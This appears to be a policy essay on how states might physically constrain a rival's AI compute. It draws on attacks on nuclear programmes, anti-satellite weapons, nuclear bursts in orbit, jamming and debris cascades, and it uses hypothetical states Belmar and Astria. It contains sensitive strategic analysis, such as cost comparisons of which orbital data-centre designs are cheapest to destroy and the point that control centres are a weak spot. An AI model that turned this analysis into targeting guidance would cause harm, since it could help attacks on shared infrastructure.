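On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that Israel feared would produce plutonium for Iraqi bombs. Iraq never rebuilt it. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on Iraqi sources, concluded that Iraq had no organised effort to build a weapon before the raid, and that the raid caused Saddam Hussein to start one in secret. Iraq switched from plutonium to enriched uranium and gave the new programme far more money and staff. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found that the programme was much larger than they had suspected and dismantled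 it.

Defenders of the raid reply that it closed off the plutonium route, and that Iraq might otherwise have had a bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Nobody can know what Saddam would have done with an intact reactor. But ending the programme took another war and years of inspections, so the raid at best delayed it until other measures could end it.

Around 2009 and 2010, the computer worm Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. Most analysts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel. Estimates of the delay range from almost nothing to about two years. Inspectors reported that Iran replaced the broken machines within months and that its total stock of enriched uranium kept growing during that time.

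In April 2021 an explosion cut off the power at Natanz and damaged more centrifuges. Within days, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent, its highest level yet and closer to the 90 percent normally used in weapons. Iran had fewer working centrifuges after the sabotage, but it used them in a more threatening way. A government that lost many of its chips might similarly pool the rest for its leading AI project.

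In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites, including Natanz and the underground plant at Fordow. A preliminary American intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, but the Pentagon soon estimated one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. War broke out again in 2026, so no one learned how long Iran would have taken to recover undisturbed. Belmar's leaders would face the same uncertainty after a strike on Astria. They could count the ruined buildings, but they would not know how many chips Astria had moved or what its researchers could do with the chips that survived.

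The comparison with AI is imperfect. Iran builds its own centrifuges and can hide a small factory, whereas most countries cannot make advanced AI chips. But companies around the world buy millions of these chips, so a developer can buy replacements commercially as long as chip factories are running and someone will sell to it.

The attacks of 2025 also made Iran's programme harder to monitor. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer verify the location of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. An AI developer could hide copies of its model's weights far more easily than Iran could hide uranium. A government that had just lost its largest data centres would also have little reason to let foreign inspectors into new ones.

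## Anti-satellite weapons and large constellations

Drones and on-site saboteurs could not reach computers in orbit, but several states can disable satellites. The owner's exposure would depend mostly on whether the chips were on thousands of small satellites or a few large ones.

### How states can disable a satellite

An anti-satellite weapon (ASAT) is any weapon built to disable or destroy a satellite. The best-known kind is the direct-ascent missile, which launches from the ground, a ship or an aircraft and hits its target without entering orbit. It needs no explosive because a satellite in low Earth orbit travels at about 7.5 km a second, fast enough for the collision alone to break it apart.

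Many missile defences could also destroy satellites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* points out that hitting a satellite can be easier than hitting another missile, if the attacker can track the satellite's orbit precisely. Some countries that have never tested an anti-satellite weapon therefore already have the basic technology for one.

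A co-orbital weapon is a satellite that manoeuvres close to another and then rams it, shoots at it or interferes with it. Inspecting or refuelling a satellite requires similar close manoeuvring, so outsiders often can't tell a weapon from a repair vehicle. *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank that assesses these threats every year, describes Chinese satellites approaching others in increasingly sophisticated ways in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 km up. Japan, France, India and Germany are planning or building "bodyguard" satellites to protect their own, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report Highlights Global Trend Toward ‘Bodyguard’ Satellites*.

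Other weapons can disable a satellite without breaking it up. Lasers can dazzle its cameras, and high-power microwaves could disrupt its electronics. Werner (2026), in *Space Force officer shares intelligence on threats to space systems*, reports that a Chinese research paper described a ground-based microwave weapon for this purpose. Jamming drowns out a radio signal, and spoofing imitates one. Neither does lasting damage, so the satellite works normally again when the attacker stops. Hackers usually start with the computers on the ground.

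The most destructive ASAT is a nuclear weapon, which could disable satellites thousands of kilometres away.

### Who has these weapons

The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) covers 13 countries that are developing ways to interfere with satellites. The United States, Russia and China have the largest arsenals, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Those three and India are the only countries that have destroyed a satellite with a missile.

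The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* says that the missile China tested in 2007 has become an operational system for attacking satellites in low orbit. U.S. intelligence agencies think China probably also wants missiles that can reach geosynchronous orbit.

In October 2026 China fired a projectile from a satellite the size of an SUV at a missile launched from Earth. Reuters could not establish whether the projectile hit, according to its report carried by AsiaOne, *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026). *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that the Pentagon confirmed China had tested a space weapon, and that two of Reuters' sources said the test left no dangerous debris. American officials worry that an interceptor built to stop missiles could also attack satellites.

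The United States had already acknowledged in September that it has weapons in orbit, but the Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, refused to say what they do. In Marcia Smith's *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons* (2026), Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation suggests that they may be jammers, which Russia and China also have in orbit.

### What the tests did

Six tests account for most of what is publicly known about destroying satellites. The numbers are approximate.

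| Test | Weapon | Altitude (km) | Tracked fragments | How long the effects lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starfish Prime, July 1962 | American nuclear warhead | 400 | None, as it had no target satellite | Radiation lasted for years |
| Solwind, September 1985 | American missile fired from a fighter jet | 525–555 | 285 | Almost 20 years |
| Fengyun-1C, January 2007 | Chinese ground-launched missile | 860 | 3,500 | Most fragments are still in orbit |
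| USA-193, February 2008 | American missile fired from a ship | 250 | 175 | 20 months |
| Mission Shakti, March 2019 | Indian ground-launched missile | 280 | 130 | Just over three years |
| Cosmos 1408, November 2021 | Russian ground-launched missile | 480 | 1,800 | Most fragments fell within three years |

Fragments from a collision at low altitude soon slow down in the atmosphere and burn up, but those from a high one can stay in orbit for decades. The Secure World Foundation counts 6,904 tracked fragments from all the American, Russian, Chinese and Indian tests, of which 2,773 were still in orbit in 2026. The foundation's *2025 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2025) counted 2,920 still in orbit, so the number in orbit fell by only 5 percent in a year.

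In each of the missile tests, a state destroyed one of its own satellites, whose orbit it knew well. No state is known to have destroyed another's satellite, and the Secure World Foundation finds that countries at war have used only non-destructive methods against satellites. The tests show that four countries can hit a single satellite, but they are poor evidence that any country could shoot down hundreds while the owner maneuvered them, jammed the interceptors and launched replacements.

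### The moratorium on destructive tests

The Russian test in 2021 forced the crew of the International Space Station to shelter in their return capsules. Five months later, the United States pledged not to conduct more destructive tests of direct-ascent missiles, and more than 30 countries have since made similar promises. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on every state to do the same. China and Russia voted against the resolution, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026), and India abstained.

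The pledge was still in force in late 2026, and no country was known to have carried out a destructive missile test since 2021. But the pledge covers only tests, so the United States can still build ASATs, station them in orbit and use them in a war. China and Russia, the rivals most likely to threaten American satellites, have made no such promise and have shown that their missiles work.

### What shooting down a constellation would cost

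SpaceX's first AI satellite is designed to orbit at 600 km and supply its chips with 120 kilowatts continuously and 150 at peak, according to TechSpot (2026). That is about enough for one rack of 72 GPUs. At Forethought's median estimate of $35.0 billion per gigawatt, or $35,000 per kilowatt, a satellite would cost $4.2 million based on its continuous power or about $5.3 million based on its peak.

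Forethought puts the cost of an ASAT in the tens of millions of dollars. Suppose Belmar wants to destroy 500 of Astria's satellites, and each one takes a single $30 million interceptor. Belmar would spend $15 billion (500 × $30 million) to destroy satellites worth about $2.6 billion (500 × $5.25 million), or almost six dollars for every dollar Astria lost.

The satellite cost estimate depends on launch prices that nobody has achieved yet. TechSpot's figures imply that each satellite weighs about two tonnes. Launching one at the current price of roughly $1,500 per kilogram, instead of the $100 that Forethought assumes, would add about $3 million to its cost. The interceptor would still cost more than three times as much as the satellite.

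A rich state might willingly pay $15 billion to stop a rival from dominating it, but the 500 satellites it could destroy for that sum would supply only 75 MW at peak, about 6 percent of the IT power of Colossus 2. The Pentagon expects Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, to cost $185 billion over its first ten years. For the same amount, Belmar could buy about 6,200 interceptors, enough to remove 925 MW, which is still less than the IT power of Colossus 2.

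Astria could also replace its losses fairly quickly. SpaceX launched about 2,500 Starlink internet satellites in 2025, so at that rate it could make 500 in ten weeks. If weight were the only limit, seven Starship flights could carry 500 AI satellites. Finding 36,000 new GPUs might take longer, and SpaceX has not yet mass-produced AI satellites. The Decoder's *SpaceX wants to put data centers in orbit* reports that the company hopes to begin doing so by the end of 2027.

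Cheaper interceptors would change the result. The United States hopes to deploy hundreds or even thousands of interceptors in orbit for Golden Dome, and mass production might lower their price. If each cost about $5 million, Belmar would spend no more than Astria lost. Belmar would still need a great many, because an interceptor in orbit is rarely close enough to a target when it is needed. Samson told Reuters that a country would need "thousands and thousands of interceptors" to cover any point on Earth.

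### Why large stations and tight clusters are easier targets

The cost comparison reverses when each target holds enough compute. At Forethought's figure of $35,000 per kilowatt, a $30 million interceptor is cheaper than any satellite with more than about 860 kilowatts of computing. SpaceX's satellites are well below that threshold, and the 40-megawatt modules in Starcloud's proposed station are far above it. The table uses the same figure for both designs and assumes that every interceptor works.

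| Target | Computing power | Interceptors | Attacker's cost | Owner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 SpaceX satellites | 75 MW | 500 | $15 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Enough SpaceX satellites to match Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 8,300 | $249 billion | $44 billion |
| One Starcloud module | 40 MW | 1 | $30 million | $1.4 billion |
| A station of 25 Starcloud modules | 1,000 MW | 25 | $750 million | $35 billion |

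If Belmar needed ten interceptors for every module, destroying the whole station would cost it $7.5 billion, still less than a quarter of what Astria would lose. Belmar might need far fewer than 25 interceptors, because the modules would share a structure and a solar array, and fragments from one could hit the others. The owner might defend such a valuable station with bodyguard satellites, but nobody has shown that they can stop a missile.

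Google's planned Suncatcher satellites would be small but would fly a kilometre or less apart, so fragments from one broken satellite could hit its neighbours within seconds. If Google's satellites cost as much as SpaceX's, an interceptor that disabled six of them would destroy at least its own cost in satellites. Google could reduce the danger by spreading them out, but it would lose the fast connections that are the reason for flying them together.

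The designs that are best for training a large model are therefore the easiest to destroy.

### What a nuclear burst would do

A nuclear weapon would largely remove the protection that comes from having many satellites. In the Starfish Prime test, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead high above the Pacific, disrupting power and radio in Hawaii, about 1,400 km away. Electrons from the radioactive debris became trapped in the Earth's magnetic field and formed an artificial radiation belt, which damaged roughly a third of the satellites then in low orbit. The belt also damaged Telstar 1, a communications satellite launched the next day, which failed within months.

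Only about two dozen satellites were in orbit then, compared with more than 13,000 in low Earth orbit today. Petersen, Qin and colleagues (2026) simulated what a one-megaton explosion would do to today's satellites in *Effects of a Nuclear Detonation in Low Earth Orbit*. The model first calculates how many satellites are close enough for the initial burst of X-rays to disable. It then follows the electrons along the magnetic field to find how many stay trapped, and adds up the dose each satellite receives on repeated passes through the belt.

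In the main scenario, the X-rays disable only 2.9 percent of the satellites. The belt disables many more, bringing the total to 25 percent after one day, 78 percent after three and about 98 percent after a week. If the satellites could tolerate three times as much radiation, 72 percent would fail in the first week and 97 percent within about two weeks.

This is close to a worst case. Petersen and colleagues chose a burst that would produce one of the most intense belts, and some other bursts would produce one more than a hundred times weaker or no lasting belt at all. The model also assumes that every satellite has the same tolerance, although real ones differ. But the study suggests that the belt is the greatest danger, and that a satellite on the far side of the world from the explosion would not be safe.

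AI satellites might do a little better or worse than the average satellite. In the model, satellite electronics sit behind 2 mm of aluminium, while Forethought assumes 10 mm for AI chips, which would stop many more electrons. But the chips also need power from solar panels, which can't be wrapped in thick metal. Cheap commercial solar cells, like those SpaceX uses on Starlink, wear out faster under radiation than the expensive ones designed for space.

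Belmar could disable almost all of a 10,000-satellite constellation worth more than $50 billion with a single warhead. For years afterward, radiation and debris might endanger any replacements Astria launched. Unlike a strike on one campus, the attack could therefore close off the whole region to orbital computing.

But a nuclear explosion in space would also disable the satellites of Belmar's allies and any that Belmar itself has in low orbit. The threat would be most believable from a state with few satellites to lose, and even that state would have to expect a severe response from everyone else. Nuclear weapons could also destroy a campus on the ground, so an owner does not escape them by moving its chips into orbit.

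### Reports of a Russian nuclear ASAT

The United States said in 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites. Russia denied this, then vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the existing ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. In 2026 General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, told Congress that Russia was pursuing such a weapon. *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (David, 2026) reports that the US Defense Intelligence Agency warned in November that the weapon could suddenly disable or degrade thousands of satellites.

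Later that month, German media reported that NATO intelligence expected Russia to launch a nuclear-armed satellite called Sputnik-S before the end of the year. The German government would not confirm the story, and the Russian embassy in Berlin called it unfounded (Cook 2026, *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*).

Pavel Podvig, an independent expert on Russian nuclear forces, calls the evidence "extremely thin" in *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?* (Cole, 2026). He says the United States eventually accepted that an earlier suspect satellite, Cosmos-2553, carried nothing nuclear. He also thinks keeping a warhead in orbit is a poor way to attack satellites, because a missile could carry one there when needed. Russia would therefore not need Sputnik-S to make the threat.

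Russia's reasons for wanting ASATs have little to do with AI. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) finds that both the Soviet Union and Russia have seen destroying American satellites as part of the opening attack in a nuclear war. If Russia destroyed some AI satellites as a warning, American leaders might therefore think that nuclear missiles would follow. This risk would be greatest if the same attack also blinded the satellites that watch for missile launches.

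### Jamming a constellation

A rival that wanted to avoid such a war would probably begin with interference it could switch off. Russia tried this against Starlink in Ukraine in 2022 with battlefield jammers. SpaceX changed its software so that signals hopped between frequencies, and Forethought judges this largely solved the problem.

Iran's campaign in 2026 was more effective. It combined radio jamming on several frequency bands with false GPS signals, which can mislead a Starlink terminal about its position. At the worst point, more than 80 percent of data packets failed to arrive.

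Even heavy packet loss might not stop people from using an AI model. If 80 percent of packets fail at random, a computer has to send each one five times on average (1 ÷ 0.2). That would ruin a video call, but a thousand-word answer is only about 6 kilobytes and could still arrive after a delay. Sending a satellite a new 4-terabyte model would be much harder. At one gigabit a second, it would take about nine hours on a clear link and almost two days with this packet loss.

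Both cases involved customers near the jammers. An owner of orbital data centres could pass results between satellites by laser and send them down to ground stations on the other side of the world. Iranian jammers that cut off users in Tehran would have little effect on an antenna in Nevada. A rival could try jamming from orbit, but it would have to cover many satellites or many ground stations at once.

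Jamming also leaves the chips working, so an owner could continue any research already loaded on its satellites and collect the results once the satellites passed beyond the jammers. Jamming is a mild and easily reversible warning, which suits the lower steps of the escalation ladder, but it would restrain an owner only while the rival kept it up.

### The weak points on the ground

A constellation with many satellites may have only a few control centres. In July 2025 a fault in SpaceX's software took Starlink offline worldwide for about two and a half hours, although its thousands of satellites were undamaged. A hacker who got into the control system might be able to cause a similar outage deliberately, or send every satellite a harmful command. Such an attack would cost far less than 500 interceptors, though nobody has publicly shown that it would work against a fleet this size.

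The owner can protect itself by building spare control centres and ground stations in several countries. China is already building tracking and command stations across Africa and South America, according to *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026) from NSDPI, a national-security institute at the University of Virginia. Antennas are much cheaper and easier to replace than data centres, so a rival that bombed a few would cause only a short interruption. Bombing the launch sites would do more lasting harm, because the owner could no longer replace satellites that failed or were destroyed.

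The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, wants operators to disclose which ground stations they depend on, and wants states, cloud companies and satellite operators to set up ways of communicating in a crisis. A government might then be less likely to mistake a software fault for an attack. But disclosure would make the ground stations easier to attack, so their owners will probably resist it.

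### Orbital designs compared with a campus on the ground

Distance protects a data centre in Ohio from most of America's enemies, but it doesn't protect a satellite in low orbit. The dawn-dusk orbits that suit solar power pass close to both poles, so as the Earth turns, a satellite in one of them passes over almost every country. China would have to get a missile past American defences to hit the data centre, but the satellite would regularly pass a few hundred kilometres above China.

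China or Russia could therefore destroy a large station more easily than an American campus with the same computing power. The station's owner could not defend it with ordinary air defences or send in technicians to repair it. A tight cluster of small satellites would probably also be easier to disable than the campus, if fragments from one satellite spread to the rest. Iran and Ukraine, which have hit data centres with drones, would have more trouble hitting either design than a building, since neither has shown that it can shoot down a satellite.

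Thousands of well-separated satellites would be much harder to destroy with missiles than a single data center campus. An attacker would need about 8,300 interceptors to destroy as much computing power as Colossus 2 has at one site. The main ways an attacker could disable most of the fleet at once are a nuclear explosion and a successful cyberattack on the control system.

Such a constellation suits inference better than training, so rivals would still have their best chance to stop an owner while it was training its model. Once the model was trained, the owner could run it on satellites that rivals could not afford to shoot down one at a time.

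## Collision cascades in orbit

A rival would not need 8,300 interceptors if the wreckage of a few satellites destroyed the rest. Objects in low orbit typically collide at about 10 km a second, and every collision creates fragments that can cause more collisions. A state that could credibly threaten to start such a chain reaction might restrain the owner of a large fleet for relatively little money. Whether the threat is credible depends on how quickly the damage would spread and how much of it would fall on the state that caused it.

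### A simple model of a cascade

In 1978 Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais of NASA treated satellites much like gas molecules in a box, which collide more often as the box fills. They warned that collisions might one day create fragments faster than the upper atmosphere removes them, a process called a debris cascade, or Kessler syndrome.

A simple version of the model follows the number of objects in orbit, N:

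dN/dt = L − N/T + bN²

Here L is the number of objects launched each year, and T is the average number of years an object stays in orbit before air resistance or its owner brings it down. The collision coefficient, b, multiplies N squared because doubling the number of objects doubles both the number that can be hit and each one's chance of being hit.

If all launches stop, L is zero and the equation becomes dN/dt = N(bN − 1/T). The number of objects then falls if N is below the critical number, 1/(bT), and keeps rising if N is above it.

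If launches continue, the population can settle only if L is at most 1/(4bT²), because otherwise bN² − N/T + L = 0 has no real solution. The table sets b at one in a million, as in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a rough research note that uses the same equation.

| Average time in orbit (T) | Critical number of objects | Highest sustainable launches a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 200,000 | 10,000 |
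| 20 years | 50,000 | 625 |
| 100 years | 10,000 | 25 |

Raising T from 5 to 100 years divides the critical number by 20 and the sustainable launch rate by 400. Low Earth orbit held 24,185 objects in 2025, according to *Is low Earth orbit getting too crowded?*, an article on research at MIT. *Averting 'Gravity'* (Gopalan and Honnappa, 2026) reports that operators launched 4,434 satellites that year.

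Forethought finds that the population grows from 20,000 to more than 200,000 within 35 years if there are 3,000 launches a year and T is 20 years. It levels off near 35,000 if T is about eight years, so prompt disposal of old satellites can prevent a cascade.

The equation probably exaggerates the speed of a cascade, because it assumes a fragment is as big a target as a satellite and leaves out operators' growing ability to steer around debris. Forethought puts the chance of a runaway cascade this century, caused by the world responding too slowly, at 25 percent, which it calls "a wild guess".

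### Why altitude matters

Most fragments near 550 km fall within years, but many at 800 km and above stay up for decades or centuries.

In February 2009 a dead Russian satellite, Cosmos 2251, hit a working American one, Iridium 33, at an altitude of about 790 km. Of more than 2,300 catalogued fragments, about 700 were still in orbit in 2026, according to Gopalan and Honnappa. About 60 percent of the fragments from China's 2007 missile test, some 70 km higher, were also still in orbit.

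Much of SpaceX's planned data-centre fleet would fly at these heights. *The Impact of Orbital Data Centers on the NSF-DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory* (2026), which studies the fleet's effect on astronomy, models 998,240 satellites between 686 and 1,002 km. Many would be in sun-synchronous orbits, a class that includes dawn-dusk orbits. A cascade there would outlast several generations of AI chips.

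### What longer simulations predict

In 2006 J.-C. Liou and Nicholas Johnson of NASA simulated a world in which nobody launched anything after 2004. The debris population stayed roughly level until about 2055, when collisions began to create fragments faster than debris fell out of orbit.

A 2013 joint study by six space agencies, including NASA and ESA, assumed that operators would prevent all explosions and that 90 percent of spacecraft would leave orbit within 25 years of ending their missions. It still projected that debris in low orbit would grow by an average of 30 percent over 200 years, with a catastrophic collision every five to nine years. The study predates fleets of thousands of satellites and did not account for them.

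In *Critical Number of Spacecraft in Low Earth Orbit*, Lewis and Kessler updated the calculation for the satellites in orbit in March 2025. They used data from real collisions to estimate that a satellite's break-up produces about 112 fragments heavy enough to break up another satellite of the same mass. A 600-gram fragment can break up a 750 kg satellite. They then calculated how many intact satellites and rocket stages each altitude could hold before fragments formed faster than they fell.

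In the model, an orbit is "unstable" if its debris will rise to a higher but steady level, and "runaway" if its debris will grow without limit. In 1999, the runaway region below 1,020 km extended from roughly 800 to 1,000 km. By 2025 it covered nearly all altitudes from 520 to 1,000 km, mainly because there were many more satellites. Lewis has since acknowledged that this assessment was probably too pessimistic, because the model assumed that satellites could not move out of the way.

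Most models that include collision avoidance assume it works equally well however much debris there is. Gopalan and Honnappa instead assume that a growing number of close approaches gradually overwhelms a satellite's ability to respond. In their model, an orbit can settle into either of two states at the same launch rate, one with little debris and many working satellites, the other with a lot of debris and few working satellites.

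To get an orbit out of the bad state, operators have to cut launches well below the rate that put it there. In one example, the cut is 26 percent if 5 percent of avoidance attempts fail even in good conditions, and 39 percent if only 0.5 percent fail, because better steering lets operators add many more satellites before the orbit enters the bad state.

These percentages come from illustrative values, not measurements. But the model suggests that an attack could do lasting harm even at a launch rate that had seemed safe, by creating a sudden burst of fragments that pushes an orbit from the good state into the bad one.

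### A million data centres in orbit

In *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations*, Lewis (2026) tested planned fleets under generous assumptions. Each fleet has an otherwise empty orbit, its satellites avoid 99 percent of potential collisions, and only 1 percent of the satellites fail. The rest work for five years and can steer until they re-enter the atmosphere.

| Fleet | Planned satellites | Result |
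|---|---|---|
| Starmind (SpaceX) | 1,000,000 | Runaway |
| Starcloud | 87,996 | Runaway if its satellites are as large as Starlink's |
| Project Sunrise (Blue Origin) | 51,600 | Runaway; the limit at 1,800 km is less than one satellite |
| Stampede (Cowboy Space) | 20,000 | Runaway if its satellites are as large as Starlink's |
| Starlink mobile service | 15,000 | Stable |

The Starlink fleet passes even though its satellites are fairly large, so altitude matters as well as size and number. Starmind fails by a wide margin. Lewis modelled Starmind's satellites on a 575 kg Starlink satellite with a cross-section of 37 square metres, and he got the same result with SpaceX's own figures of 3,000 kg and 800 square metres.

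The limits leave little room for computing at the higher altitudes. At 700 km, an empty orbit could hold about 16,800 Starlink-sized satellites before collisions set off runaway growth in debris. The limit is roughly inversely proportional to a satellite's cross-section, so for the much larger Starmind design it would be about 800 to 1,600, depending on which way the panels face. At 120 kilowatts each, those satellites would supply between 90 and 190 MW, less than a sixth of the IT power of Colossus 2. An owner could use several altitudes, but debris from the higher ones would drift down through the lower ones.

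Exceeding the limit would not ruin an orbit quickly, because the runaway threshold describes what happens over unlimited time and the early stages of a cascade are slow. An owner who expected to dominate the world within five years could put up far more satellites than the orbit can sustain and leave the consequences to others. For the same reason, a rival could not stop the owner in time by starting a slow cascade.

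### Losing control within days

Crowded orbits could become dangerous much sooner if satellites stopped steering. Starlink satellites made 148,696 avoidance manoeuvres between June and November 2025, about one every 1.8 minutes across the fleet. *An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025) proposed the CRASH Clock, which measures the average time until a possible collision if every satellite in low orbit stopped manoeuvring.

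Thiele and colleagues treat satellites as if they moved randomly within thin layers of space, and multiply the density of objects by their speed and by the area in which a collision could happen. When the paper first appeared in December 2025, it put the clock at 2.8 days for June 2025, as Gizmodo's *New ‘CRASH Clock’ Warns of 2.8-Day Window Before Likely Orbital Collision* reported. They later revised that to 5.5 days. The table gives their current values, mostly from the Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock* page, with the chance of at least one possible collision in the first 24 hours.

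| Date | CRASH Clock | Chance within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 164 days | 0.6% |
| January 2020 | 102 days | 1% |
| January 2022 | 26 days | 4% |
| June 2025 | 5.5 days | 17% |
| May 2026 | 2.5 days | 33% |

A "possible collision" includes two satellites passing within 10 metres, even if they do not touch. With a stricter distance of 4.8 metres, the clock for June 2025 would be 23 days. With either distance, the time had fallen to about one-thirtieth of its 2018 value.

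The clock does not measure how close a cascade is. Thiele and colleagues compare a major collision to the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which did serious damage but did not end shipping. Other satellites could keep operating after such a collision, but at greater risk.

A solar storm could cause a loss of control by making the upper atmosphere swell, so that satellites drift from their predicted paths. During a three-day storm in May 2024, nearly half of all active satellites in low orbit manoeuvred to hold their positions, which made collisions very hard to predict. A cyberattack might also cause a loss of control, although Starlink satellites plan their avoidance manoeuvres automatically and might keep steering for a while without their control centre.

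A nuclear explosion would be worse, because dead satellites cannot steer and collisions could begin before the radiation had finished disabling the rest.

The same formula gives a rough idea of the risk from a million data-centre satellites. If SpaceX spread them evenly between 686 and 1,002 km, they would be about 24 times as densely packed as the busiest Starlink layer. If no satellites steered, two would pass within 10 metres of each other about every 11 days in that Starlink layer, and every two or three minutes in the new fleet.

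This estimate is probably too high, because many of SpaceX's satellites would travel in the same direction in nearly the same plane. But even if the true rate were a thousand times lower, two satellites would pass that close about every day and a half. The owner of a fleet this dense would need to keep control of it at all times.

### What debris would do to orbital computing

Debris has not yet been a serious problem for satellites that can steer. Forethought found no confirmed case of debris disabling a Starlink satellite in roughly 27,000 satellite-years of operation, which suggests an annual risk per satellite below about one in 9,000. The much larger AI satellites would start with a higher risk because they are easier to hit.

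The table estimates the cost of a rising debris risk. It starts from Forethought's median figure of $35.0 billion for one gigawatt in orbit over five years and assumes that the owner replaces every satellite that debris destroys. The last column is scaled from Forethought's pessimistic scenario for the aftermath of a cascade, in which a satellite takes two fatal hits a year and one launch in 200 fails.

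| Fatal hits per satellite per year | Average working life | Five-year cost of 1 GW | Launches lost to debris |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.8 years | $37 billion | 1 in 20,000 |
| 0.2 | 3.2 years | $55 billion | 1 in 2,000 |
| 2 | 6 months | $350 billion | 1 in 200 |

A risk of about 3 percent a year would be enough to make orbit more expensive than a site on the public grid, which costs $37.6 billion. Most companies would stop building in orbit well before the risk reached 20 percent. A state that valued a fleet its enemies couldn't bomb might pay $55 billion a gigawatt, but it would be very unlikely to pay $350 billion.

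Launches would remain possible during a cascade because a rocket passes through the most crowded region in about eight minutes, while a satellite stays there for years. In an even more extreme case, Forethought estimates that about 22 percent of launches would fail and the average satellite would last less than four days. A cascade could therefore make orbit useless for computing long before it made space unreachable.

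An owner could avoid some of the damage by flying satellites lower. SpaceX is already lowering many Starlink satellites, partly because there is less debris at lower altitudes. Stronger air resistance there can shorten a satellite's working life, and fragments from higher collisions would still pass through on their way down. But debris would clear much sooner than at 900 km.

A single large station would have fewer options for dealing with debris. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) points out that a data centre kilometres across would struggle to dodge debris, and that low orbit already contains more than a million pieces between 1 and 10 cm. Pieces that small are usually impossible to track. Shields can stop some of them, and a hole in a solar panel would not necessarily disable the station, but it would need components that kept working after repeated punctures.

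Nobody could quickly clean up an orbit after a collision cascade. According to Gopalan and Honnappa, no one had removed a single piece of debris as of 2026. The planned removal missions cost around $100 million each and will each target one or a few large objects, but a cascade would produce thousands of small ones.

A serious cascade would most likely close the higher altitudes to computing for decades and make the lower ones more expensive. This would matter most to an owner that had already moved much of its compute into the higher orbits, while an owner with most of its chips still on Earth would lose an option for expansion.

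### Who would be willing to ruin an orbit

Debris can hit any country's satellites, so a state with many satellites would harm itself by creating it. The United States has the most to lose, since Starlink alone had more than 11,000 satellites in October 2026. China has fewer, but two of its operators plan fleets totalling more than 28,000. As those fleets grow, China will have a stronger reason to avoid debris, even though there will also be more American computing in orbit for it to threaten.

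Self-interest does not always stop a state from creating debris. Russia's 2021 missile test forced the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russian cosmonauts, to shelter. Russia also has far fewer satellites than the United States, so it could expect to lose less in a debris war, though it would still suffer some harm.

Forethought worries most about a state that is reckless or has little to lose in orbit. Such a state could threaten to release debris that would destroy many data centres at once. Forethought gives North Korea as an example of an isolated state that might not care about the world's reaction. North Korea has nuclear weapons and long-range missiles but has never tested an anti-satellite weapon.

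A collision cascade would also harm countries with few satellites of their own. The Space Review's *Space race or space divide* notes that developing countries want satellites for weather forecasting and farming, and that crowding by rich countries' fleets would make those satellites riskier and more expensive. A government that ruined an orbit to stop one American company would also anger dozens of countries outside the dispute.

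Forethought thinks a state that deliberately filled an orbit with debris could do more damage than one that shot at satellites and hoped for a cascade. But this would take many launches, so it would be hard to do quickly or in secret. Other states could watch for preparations, and inspectors could check rocket payloads. Forethought suggests that better-enforced limits on anti-satellite weapons would probably help most.

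Suppose Belmar rates the harm from losing its satellites and angering its allies at 20 points, and the harm from Astrian dominance at 100. Ruining the orbit is then worthwhile only if it lowers Astria's chance of dominance by more than 20 percentage points. While Astria is still training its model on Earth, debris would hardly affect that chance, so Belmar has no reason to carry out the threat and Astria has little reason to believe it.

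Belmar's calculation could change once Astria was running the finished model mostly from orbit and using it against its neighbours. If wrecking the orbit then cut Astria's chance of dominance from 80 percent to 40, Belmar would gain 40 points and lose 20. Belmar would need a way to disable the fleet within days, because a cascade that took decades would come too late. Astria could weaken the threat by keeping enough chips on the ground to run the model without its satellites.

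## Whose power is exposed: states, companies and third parties

Astria and Belmar are states, but companies own most of the world's AI compute. SpaceX, whose satellites Belmar might want to disable, has no missiles or army. It relies on the United States to deter foreign attackers, but it has no comparable protection against the United States itself.

### What a company's own government can do

The American government could stop much of SpaceX's AI work without damaging anything. SpaceX would need about 240 years to put the full Starmind fleet in orbit at the launch rate the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) currently allows for Starship. The FCC's approval also requires the satellites to communicate mainly by laser, and SpaceX must switch off any backup radio signal that causes documented harm to another operator, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital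 Data Center Constellation*.

Officials can refuse a data centre a grid connection or a permit for gas turbines. A 2025 Texas law requires new large data centres to be able to cut their use of grid power in an emergency. A government could also seize a data centre, although American courts might rule against it. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

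Antitrust law, which limits monopolies, works slowly. The US government sued the oil company Standard Oil in 1906, and the Supreme Court did not order its break-up until 1911. If an intelligence recursion took only months, a lawsuit filed on the day it began would finish far too late.

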